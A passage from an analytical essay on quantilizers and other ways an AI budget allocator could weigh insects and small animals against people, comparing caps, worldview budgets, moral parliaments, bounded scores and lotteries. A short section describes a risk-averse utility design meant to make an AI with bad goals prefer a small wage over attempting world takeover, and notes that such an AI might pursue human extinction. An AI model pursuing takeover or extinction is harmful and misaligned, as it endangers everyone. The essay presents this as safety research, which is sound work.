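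The quantilizer's bound on harm is also relative to the harm people already do. Williams points out that Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, that is as bad as killing a million people. If ordinary farm budgets contribute to harm on that scale, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could contribute up to 100 times as much and stay within its bound.

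The bound also does little to limit how much good the agent leaves undone. We could count this loss by defining cost as how far an allocation falls short of the best possible one, which makes cost never negative. Suppose the best allocation does 1,000 units of good, the average one in the record does 1, and none does harm. The average cost is then 999, so the bound at q = 0.01 is 99,900. But no allocation can have a cost above 1,000, so the bound rules nothing out. It would rule something out only if q were above 0.999, and the agent would then almost purely imitate past choices.

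Williams considers a society that tries to stay innocent by doing as little as possible. It might avoid anything like murder or slavery, but it would fail in every duty to help others, and its children would be as ignorant as their parents. A quantilizer is less cautious, since it can make a rare good proposal up to 1/q times as common, but it does no better than that society with good proposals that nobody in the record ever made.

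### Whether insects could outweigh a human life

Someone could accept that the record has moral blind spots and still think it is right about insects. On this view, the score is wrong to let a great many tiny benefits add up to more than a human life. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, sets out the argument for this view and then rejects it.

Lohmar defines a low-welfare species as one whose members' range of lifetime welfare is several orders of magnitude smaller than ours. Silkworms would probably qualify. Rethink Priorities' median estimate of 0.002 compares a silkworm's welfare range with a human's at a given moment, but a silkworm lives for about two months and a human for about 80 years, so over a lifetime its range would be about 1/240,000 of a human's. Lohmar asks whether any number of benefits to such animals could outweigh saving one person who would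 go on to live a long, good life.

The argument that no number of silkworms can outweigh a person starts from the fact that an animal's welfare range limits how much anyone can benefit it. Even the largest benefit to a silkworm is therefore tiny compared with saving a human life. The argument then assumes that no number of comparatively tiny benefits can outweigh a large one. This assumption has some intuitive support. Many people think we should save a life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, though they would accept that preventing enough cases of permanent paralysis could matter more than saving one life.

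Lohmar's counterexample is an imaginary species with far greater welfare than ours. Suppose we can either give one of its members a benefit a million times the largest a human can receive, or use the same resources to give a billion humans that largest benefit. Helping the humans does a thousand times as much good in total. But each human's benefit is tiny compared with the creature's, so the premise implies that we should help the creature, however many humans there are. Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong. He also thinks we can trust our judgement more here than about insects, because no such species is known to exist and we have almost nothing to gain from the answer.

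A defender of the premise could reply that saving a human life is a large benefit in absolute terms, whereas everything an insect can gain is small. Lohmar finds this suspiciously convenient. Members of the imaginary species would presumably draw the line between small and large benefits above anything a human could gain, and we have no good reason to think our line is the right one.

Lohmar adds two arguments in favour of low-welfare species. The first appeals to fairness. If a human life always comes first, and we can nearly always use money to save human lives, we should never help insects, however cheap helping them becomes. It would also be wrong to spend a minute letting a trapped bee out of a room, because the minutes we saved would eventually add up to enough to help a person. Lohmar compares this to putting one healthy person's life ahead of any number of disabled people's lives,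 which nearly everyone would find unfair.

The second argument appeals to empathy. An insect's life may be short and its pleasures faint, but they are all it has. We can ask how they would matter to a being with that life, even if the insect can't think about the question. Lohmar thinks it is arrogant to treat an insect's greatest goods as irrelevant whenever ours are at stake.

Lohmar ends with a principle he calls Compare Absolute and Relative Magnitudes. One benefit is relevant to another if it is large enough in comparison, either in absolute terms or relative to what each beneficiary could gain. Headaches fail both tests against a human life. Saving an insect's life passes the relative test, so enough insects could outweigh a person. The absolute test covers cases such as a headache that is as bad for a person as death is for a bee. That headache is trivial relative to a human life,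 but Lohmar thinks we should still spare all of humanity a headache rather than save one bee.

Even if Lohmar is right, his principle only determines which benefits can compete at all. It doesn't establish how many insects equal one person in the impartial score. It could also exclude some small-animal budgets. A programme that improved the lives of a trillion mites by a thousandth of their welfare range each would probably fail both tests against a human life, although the impartial score would add up the tiny gains. The principle is also hard to apply to farmland, which mainly changes how many soil animals exist. Lohmar writes about benefits to individuals, and it isn't clear who benefits when fewer mites are born.

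A quantilizer that draws on household giving would sometimes help small animals, which is roughly the minimum that Lohmar's idea of fairness requires. But past giving would limit how much it helps, whereas Lohmar thinks the help should depend on how much good we can do. He calls his conclusion very preliminary and accepts that someone may find a better answer to the problem of the high-welfare species.

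### The case for the record

One defence of relying on past human choices is that the small-animal conclusion counts against the theory behind the score, as Schwitzgebel suggests in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*. If he is right, donors who ignore insects may be avoiding an error in that theory.

A commenter on his post replied that a much weaker view leads to the same conclusion. It is enough to believe that promoting general welfare is very important, that pleasure is part of welfare, and that more welfare is better. Sebo agrees that the problem extends beyond utilitarianism, since anyone who accepts a duty to help others or to avoid harming them has to weigh a few large animals against many small ones. Lohmar suggests that the conclusion may seem absurd only because the number of small animals is so hard to grasp.

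The commenter's reply is probably too weak, because a person can care a great deal about general welfare without thinking that the largest total is always best. But Schwitzgebel's suggestion does little to support quantilizing either. If the theory is wrong, the designer should replace the score, whereas a quantilizer keeps the ranking that the bad theory produces and follows it less closely.

Past human choices may also reflect values that the score omits. Governments pay the pensions they promised, and charities keep their commitments to the communities they serve, but a total of pleasure and pain gives promises no weight of their own. Sebo notes that even utilitarians have reason to respect rights in practice, because societies need such norms to promote welfare.

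Critics can reply that the sampler copies people's prejudices as well as their promises. It may not protect the promises well either. Suppose 30% of the budgets in a record cut pensions that a government had promised, and these budgets score highest because they spend the savings on something more efficient. At q = 0.01, the agent breaks the promise every time. Sampling protects a value only if people violate it less often than q, or if violations don't raise the score.

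Uncertainty about how much insects matter doesn't automatically make the record of past choices a reasonable compromise, though many people who are unsure may see it as one. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the world's small animals matter 10,000 times as much as humanity or only one ten-thousandth as much. If they measure in units of human welfare, small animals matter about 5,000 times as much as humanity on average, but if they measure in units of small-animal welfare, humanity matters about 5,000 times as much as small animals. Because the result depends on which unit they hold fixed, the expected-value calculation can't settle the question by itself, and it doesn't support the present division of money either.

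Consent is a different kind of reason to defer to past choices. A person can spend her own savings on mites without anyone's permission, but a finance ministry spends money that taxpayers had to pay, and a charity spends money that donors gave for a purpose. People who paid for hospitals could reasonably object if an agent spent the money on springtails, even if its welfare calculation was correct. What people have funded before is at least some evidence of what they would accept.

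It is weak evidence, though. At q = 0.01, a budget that one official in 10,000 would propose can come up in 1% of draws, and the other 9,999 officials never agreed to it. Citizens could vote for the procedure, including the record, the score and the value of q, but they could also vote for a maximizer. Consent is therefore a reason to ask people rather than to sample from their past choices. The people who pay for a policy are also not always the ones it affects. Taxpayers in 1800 may have been content with how their government treated slaves, and insects affected by a farm subsidy cannot consent to it.

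The last defence is that a mistaken shift to small animals could be harmful and hard to reverse. Suppose a permanent change to a habitat would do one unit of good a year for a century if the insects there have bad lives, and one unit of harm a year if they have good ones. A designer who is 60% sure that their lives are bad can expect 20 units of good from acting now. If ten years of research would settle the question, the designer can expect 54 units from waiting and then acting only if the lives are bad. Acting now is better only if the designer is more than 91% sure. If the change were easy to reverse, the designer could act now, undo it after ten years if the lives turn out to be good, and expect 56 units.

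These numbers favour research and reversible spending, which past budgets don't reliably provide. The p/q limit treats a one-year grant and a permanent change to a habitat the same way. Critics will add that waiting has victims too, and that people made similar pleas to delay abolition. Williams concedes that Southerners were right that abolition would damage their economy, but they were wrong to think this could outweigh the importance of ending slavery.

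Williams draws a lesson about rigid rules from the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject, but too few states ratified it. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war. Williams thinks even they should have seen that they might be wrong about slavery, and that preventing a war did not justify locking it in. He prefers laws with sunset clauses, which lapse unless people who have lived under them renew them. A designer could give a base distribution a sunset clause too, so that the agent stops using it after, say, five years unless somebody renews it.

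### Four ways to reform the record

If the existing record is unfair to small animals but too useful to abandon, a designer could look for better choices to copy, such as those people make after they have had time to think, heard objections and compared causes side by side. This might not raise p, because discussion could strengthen people's preference for humans as well as their attention to numbers. If nearly everyone settled on health programmes afterwards, p could fall below its present level, and animal advocates would object to the result. Others would object to the method itself, for instance because they give out of religious duty or gratitude and don't think a discussion should override that.

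**Donors who have studied the question** would almost certainly have a higher p. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 donors who have read widely about insect minds give most of their money to small animals. Then p is 5%, and if small-animal budgets rank first, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks one. But people who already care about insects are the most likely to read about them. If a researcher assigned the same reading to 1,000 ordinary donors and only five switched to giving mostly to small animals, p would be 0.5% and the quantilizer would have a 50% chance of picking a small-animal budget.

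Ordinary donors could fairly ask who decided what counts as studying the question. Grilo and Alonso both know the subject well but disagree about whether nematodes matter. Williams complains that much of the public rejects well-established science, such as evolution, but he also says experts have no consensus on moral theory for the public to reject.

A citizens' assembly, in which residents chosen by lottery hear evidence and make recommendations, would have a better claim to public consent. Its effect on p depends on what the designer copies. Suppose an assembly has 100 members, two of whom would give most of the money to small animals. If the base distribution uses each member's own allocation, p is 2% and the quantilizer picks a small-animal budget every time at q = 0.01. If it uses only the final recommendations of such assemblies, p is probably zero. Elected politicians might object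 that the members answer to no voters, and animal advocates that every member is human. Everyone would have an interest in which experts speak.

The designer could also give recent choices more weight. Suppose that a record covers 100 years, with the same number of allocations each year, and that small-animal budgets make up one in 1,000 allocations in the last ten years and none before then. With equal weights, p is 0.01%, and the AI has a 1% chance of choosing a small-animal budget at q = 0.01. That chance rises to 5% if an allocation's weight halves every ten years, and to 9.7% if it halves every two years.

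Recent decisions are not necessarily better ones. An agent that favoured recent decisions in 1861 would have given extra weight to the Corwin Amendment, which was meant to protect slavery from federal interference. People who regard concern for insects as a passing fashion would object to favouring recent decisions now, and people who want much faster change would find it too timid. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the second objection about AI systems in general, arguing that training on present preferences entrenches present blind spots, and that merely following people's values as they change still tends to reinforce the status quo.

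They propose that AI systems should learn how moral views change and anticipate the next steps. To study this, they trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st and used the models as stand-ins for people of the time. Some of their algorithms followed each century's preferences, while others extrapolated past changes into the future. The simplest extrapolation consistently did worse than both following those preferences and a more elaborate extrapolation.

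Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Nearly all the texts are in English, and the models did not reflect historical values very well. The test also counts movement toward the values of later centuries as progress, so it assumes that later values are better.

For budgets, the answer would depend heavily on how the designer extends the trend. Suppose p was 0.01% in one decade and 0.03% in the next. If p keeps rising by 0.02 percentage points a decade, it reaches 0.13% after five more decades, and the chance of a small-animal budget at q = 0.01 is 13%. If p instead keeps tripling each decade, p reaches 7.3%, and the agent picks a small-animal budget every time. An agent that used either forecast today would be acting on choices nobody has made yet, so the argument from consent would no longer support it.

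### Who chooses the record

A designer who can't decide between two records could mix them. Suppose that p is 0.005% among ordinary donors and 5% among donors who have read widely about insect minds, and that small-animal budgets rank first. The table shows the agent's choices at q = 0.01.

| Weight on well-read donors | p in the mixed record | Chance of a small-animal budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
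| 1% | 0.055% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.50% | 50% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 100% |

The score and q are the same in every row. Raising the weight from zero to a fifth takes the agent from almost never funding small animals to always funding them. No theorem about quantilizers determines what the weight should be, because they all take the base distribution as given. The designer has to decide whose choices count and how much, which is a large part of the disagreement about insects.

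The designer might try to leave this decision to a quantilizer as well, by having it choose among candidate records. The quantilizer would need a score to rank them. If the score were impartial welfare, the records with the most spending on small animals would rank highest, while a score based on agreement with present opinion would favor ordinary giving. Someone would also have to choose the quantilizer's base distribution over records.

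## Whether an explicit limit would work better than random selection

Choosing a record of past decisions is an indirect way to limit spending on insects. A designer who thinks small animals should get at most 8% of the money, which is their average share in the running example at q = 0.01, could set that limit explicitly.

No published work seems to compare such limits on a single case, so the figures below come from applying each limit to the running example. A small-animal budget again scores 100 and a good ordinary budget 50. The agent may now split its money between budgets, and a mixture scores the weighted average of its parts.

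### A cap on the money

A maximizer with an 8% cap on small-animal spending would put a tenth of the money into a small-animal budget and the rest into a good ordinary one. It scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, the same as the quantilizer's expected score. But it gives small animals 8% every time, whereas the quantilizer gives them 80% one time in ten. The designer has to choose a percentage and define spending on small animals, but doesn't need a record of human choices or a value for q.

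The definition of insect spending is a weak point, because a maximizer has an incentive to look for spending that helps insects but counts as something else. For example, it could fund flower strips as agriculture.

The cap also doesn't control side effects. If soil animals have bad lives, a capped maximizer could put the other 92% of its money into the health-policy fund, which comes first in Grilo's ranking because it adds so much farmland. None of that money is meant for small animals, so the agent would stay within its cap while still basing its choice almost entirely on the effects on mites and worms.

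### Separate budgets for separate outlooks

A designer could instead divide the money among several moral outlooks and have the AI spend each share according to one outlook. When Open Philanthropy adopted this policy, it noted that following its single best guess would mean funding only animal welfare, or only global health, or only some other category. The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, lists four outlooks, focused on global health, global catastrophes, scientific progress and animals.

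Coefficient Giving's main argument for dividing its money among these outlooks is that they may have no common scale. Other people may think that someone who counts animal and human suffering equally is missing what is distinctively bad about human suffering. Coefficient Giving therefore divides money by how credible it finds each outlook overall, and accepts that this won't maximize impact by any single standard. Its second argument is that returns fall as an outlook's best projects get funded. It concedes that this argument is weaker when one outlook looks overwhelmingly stronger than the others, as spending on small animals does on an impartial score.

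Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars using a method like this one, although no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supports it.

If an impartial outlook controls 10% of the money in the running example and spends it on a small-animal budget, small animals get 8% of the total for certain, even if small-animal budgets score a million instead of 100. The designer has to choose the outlooks and their shares, and Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for this. Open Philanthropy once expected to recommend about 10% of its capital for "straightforward charity", mostly GiveWell's picks, but it left open how much the share for farmed animals would grow.

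The argument about numbers also applies within the animal budget, where hens compete with shrimp for money and shrimp compete with mites. An impartial maximizer with that budget might not spend it on an animal charity. If soil animals have bad lives, it would prefer the health-policy fund to making shrimp slaughter less painful, so it might spend the animal budget on campaigns to reduce salt consumption.

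Side effects would at least not influence how 90% of the money is spent, because an outlook concerned only with people controls that share. The side effects could still be very large. If soil animals have good lives, each dollar given to GiveWell's charities does about 360 times as much harm as a dollar spent helping shrimp does good.

### A parliament of moral theories

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine decisions being made by a moral parliament, where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. They prefer a version that builds on proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

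Suppose the impartial theory has 10% of the delegates and a theory that counts only people has 90%. If they vote this way without making deals, a small-animal budget wins 10% of the time. This is like the quantilizer's result, except that the probability comes from credence in the theory instead of the record of human choices.

Delegates who dislike the gamble could bargain instead. The Nash bargaining solution picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, with each gain raised to the power of that side's credence. If each side would otherwise spend its own share of the money, small animals get 8% for certain. If nobody can spend anything without a deal, small animals get 10% when their budgets score a million, but nothing when their budgets score 100, because the impartial delegates also value hospitals and concede.

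Another rule averages the theories' scores, weighted by credence, and picks the option with the highest average. Under the theory that counts only people, a small-animal budget scores 10 because a fifth of its money still helps people. Its average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, below the hospital's 50, so small animals get nothing. If the impartial theory's score rises from 100 to a million, the average is about 100,000 and small animals get 80% of the money. A parliament that uses this rule therefore doesn't limit their share.

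Rethink Priorities launched a fund in 2026 that uses a parliamentary model to allocate money. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model scores each charitable fund under several worldviews, each with its own credence, animal weights and attitude to risk. It combines the worldviews under six different rules and averages the results. It allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, and a fund becomes less attractive as it receives more.

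Averaging the rules doesn't remove the problem of extreme scores. In the running example, if averaging by credence had a weight of 20% and bargaining had 80%, small animals would get 22.4% of the money once their budgets scored a million.

The designer of a parliament has to choose the theories, their credences, the rules and the weights on the rules in advance. When Rethink Priorities announced the fund, Grilo objected to an online quiz that lets donors use the same model. The quiz's lowest option above zero sets a shrimp's welfare range at 0.1% of a human's, but he thought a millionth was also reasonable. Rethink Priorities replied that donors with detailed views could enter their own numbers in an advanced mode. On the similar problem of how much weight to give the far future, it said that using 14 worldviews let it avoid choosing between no weight and enough to outweigh everything else.

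A parliament could deal with side effects if its delegates bargained over them. Impartial delegates might accept less money for insects in return for a change in how much wild land clinics use. But the announcement says only that the model's measures may expand to cover more of each fund's effects on other causes.

### A score that levels off

The remaining approach changes the score so that each additional amount of help for small animals counts for less. The simplest version caps the small-animal part of the score. A small-animal budget scores 100 points, 90 from small animals and 10 from people. If the small-animal part can add at most 9 points, the best mixture puts a tenth of the money into a small-animal budget, and small animals get 8% of all the money.

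Oddly, this limit gives small animals less money as the stakes rise. If a small-animal budget scores a million points, less than 0.001% of the money is enough to earn the 9 points. If the small-animal part of the score is only 45 points, earning the 9 takes 16% of the money, twice as much as in the earlier example. The share can't go above 18%, because below 40 points ordinary budgets are the better choice.

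A ceiling stops Pascal's bugging only if the agent applies it to each possibility before averaging. For example, the ceiling might be 9 points, with a 1% chance that mites are sentient and 900 points at stake if they are. If the agent averages first, that chance is worth 9 points, and the ceiling doesn't reduce it. If the agent applies the ceiling first, the 900 points become 9, and the chance is worth only 0.09 points.

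Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a smooth curve of this type for a different purpose. Forethought, a research organisation, wants AIs to value extra resources less and less, so that an AI with bad goals would rather accept a small, reliable wage than gamble on taking over the world. Its formula is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's own wealth and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe.

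The proposal does not deal with the number of animals, but a designer could replace w with the impartial score. This changes nothing if the agent is certain of every score, because the curve keeps the options in the same order, but it matters when scores are uncertain. Suppose each small-animal budget's 100 points are an expected score, from a one in ten chance of 1,000 points and otherwise none. With α = 0.01, such a budget is worth 0.10, compared with 0.39 for a good ordinary budget and just under 0.10 for a poor one. The small-animal budgets drop from first place to just above the poor ones, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 never picks them.

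The curve limits how much gains can count but not losses, which makes it dangerous where budgets can harm small animals. With α = 0.01, a gain of 1,000 points counts as about 1, while a loss of 1,000 counts as about −22,000. An agent with this score would do almost anything to avoid a small chance of a large loss. Forethought likewise warns that a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against even worse futures. It therefore advises companies not to combine this curve with unconstrained welfare maximization, which is what an impartial score amounts to.

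A designer who wants to control side effects should therefore limit the small-animal part in both directions. In the earlier model, where side effects varied 100 times as much as effects on people, suppose that the small-animal part can add or subtract at most one standard deviation of the effects on people. If effects on people and small animals are unrelated, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 then raises human welfare by 2.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 without the limit. Small animals still gain about 80, compared with 267 without the limit. If budgets that help people tend to be worse for small animals (a correlation of −0.3), people gain 2.12 with the limit and lose 0.78 without it.

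An explicit limit keeps side effects on small animals from deciding the whole ranking, though the actual effects can still be any size. The designer has to state in advance the most human welfare that small animals may outweigh.

There is some evidence that developers could train a language model to follow such a curve. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described a character with this attitude to resources and trained four models to adopt it. In two of them, the attitude carried over to unfamiliar situations better than it did after training directly on the test's own type of question. By contrast, a reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

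| Rule | Small animals' share if their budgets score 100 | Share if they score a million | Is the limit certain? | Does it control side effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 8% on average | 8% on average | Only on average | No |
| Cap of 8% on money | 8% | 8% | Yes | No |
| Separate budgets, 10% impartial | 8% | 8% | Yes | Keeps them out of the other 90% of decisions |
| Parliament, each side able to spend its own share | 8% | 8% | Yes | Only if delegates bargain over them |
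| Parliament, scores averaged by credence | 0 | 80% | No limit | No |
| Small-animal part of the score limited to 9 points either way | 8% | Under 0.001% | Yes, at most 18% | Limits their effect on the ranking |

### Safety criteria or chance

An aspiration-based agent aims for an acceptable range of results instead of the highest score. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the example of buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. For a budget, the instruction might be to provide at least a certain amount of benefit to people, spend no more than 8% on small animals and keep the change in farmland within 100 hectares. Given an accurate model of the world, their algorithm can find a policy that meets the instruction if one exists.

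The limits apply to averages, so a 10% chance of giving small animals 80% of the budget would satisfy the 8% limit. But the designer can also limit probabilities directly, for example by instructing the AI to keep the chance of a small-animal budget below 1%. A quantilizer limits the same chance indirectly, through p and q.

Many plans usually satisfy an instruction. Members of the project think the agent should choose among them by explicit safety criteria rather than at random, because unsafe plans may be too common for a random choice to avoid. Nearly every ordinary budget has side effects on soil animals, which supports their point. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria, including low variance in the results, staying close to a default policy (such as one learned from people), and avoiding situations in which the agent could cause disorder in its surroundings.

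A defender of quantilizers can reply that an explicit limit protects only against harms somebody thought to list. Suppose the farm scheme that leads to a famine meets every limit on animals, farmland and cost. A maximizer with those limits will choose it every time if it scores highest, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will still choose it at most 1% of the time.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Dima and colleagues grant that choosing at random among adequate actions can be a useful safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. They also don't want the agent to maximize its safety criteria, and instead suggest a weighted lottery in which safer actions have better odds. The project's introduction, *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, calls its approach largely complementary to quantilization.

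### Settling public money by lottery

Many people would be uneasy if a finance ministry used a random number to decide whether to fund hospitals or mites. Citizens can reasonably expect an official to explain why this year's money went where it did. The official could truthfully say that the quantilizer's draw came out that way, but that isn't a reason to prefer mites to hospitals.

A draw is also easy to abuse. If an official secretly ran the quantilizer ten times at q = 0.01, there would be a 65% chance that at least one run produced a small-animal budget. The official could then announce whichever result they liked, which would remove the limit on rare choices. To prevent this, a ministry would have to fix the number of draws in advance and let outsiders check the random numbers.

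A lottery is arguably justified when people have equal claims to something they can't share. In 2008 Oregon held one for places in its public health insurance programme because far more people wanted places than it could afford. A lottery that gave insects a 10% chance of help might also seem fairer to them than a rule that always puts people first. Lohmar objected to that rule because insects would never get any help under it.

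But the quantilizer's odds don't measure the strength of anyone's claim. Money is also easy to divide, unlike a place in an insurance programme. The agent could put 1% of the money into each of the 100 budgets it keeps, and small animals would then get 8% without a random draw. If harm rises in proportion to spending, or faster, the cost bound still applies to this mixture. The bound can fail for projects that need a minimum amount, since a hundredth of the money needed for a hospital may help nobody and be wasted.

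Dividing the money is therefore better unless the projects can't be scaled down, in which case random selection makes more sense. The choice between the two methods matters less over thousands of equal-sized grants.

### A cap and a quantilizer together

A designer can combine a cap with quantilizing by removing every budget that exceeds the cap from the record and quantilizing over the rest. In the running example, this removes the ten small-animal budgets and leaves 9,990. Quantilizing can then make a remaining budget at most 100.1 times as likely as it is among people's choices, compared with 100 times without the cap, so the cap barely weakens the protection against unlisted harms. The cap also stops small-animal budgets from becoming more common as the agent's own choices enter later records, as long as the designer applies it each time.

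The quantilizer in turn reduces the risk from gaps in the cap's definition. Suppose one budget in 10,000 funds an insect programme that the accounts list as agriculture, and that budget scores highest. A capped maximizer will choose it every time, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% will choose it 1% of the time.

This combination gives small animals nothing in the running example, because the other 9,990 budgets contain no money for them. A designer who wants to give them exactly 8% could reserve a tenth of the money for the ten small-animal budgets and quantilize each part separately. But with only ten budgets in that part, an agent with q = 0.5 picks one of the best five, which makes each of those five 2,000 times as likely as it is in the full record. If harm is proportional to spending, the reserved tenth alone could cause up to 200 times the record's average harm,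 twice the limit for an ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.01.

Removing budgets is a poor way to deal with side effects, because so many budgets have them. If a limit on farmland excluded half the record, the AI could become 200 times as likely as people to choose any given remaining budget. Limiting how much small animals can contribute to the score avoids this, because it changes the ranking but keeps every budget in the record.
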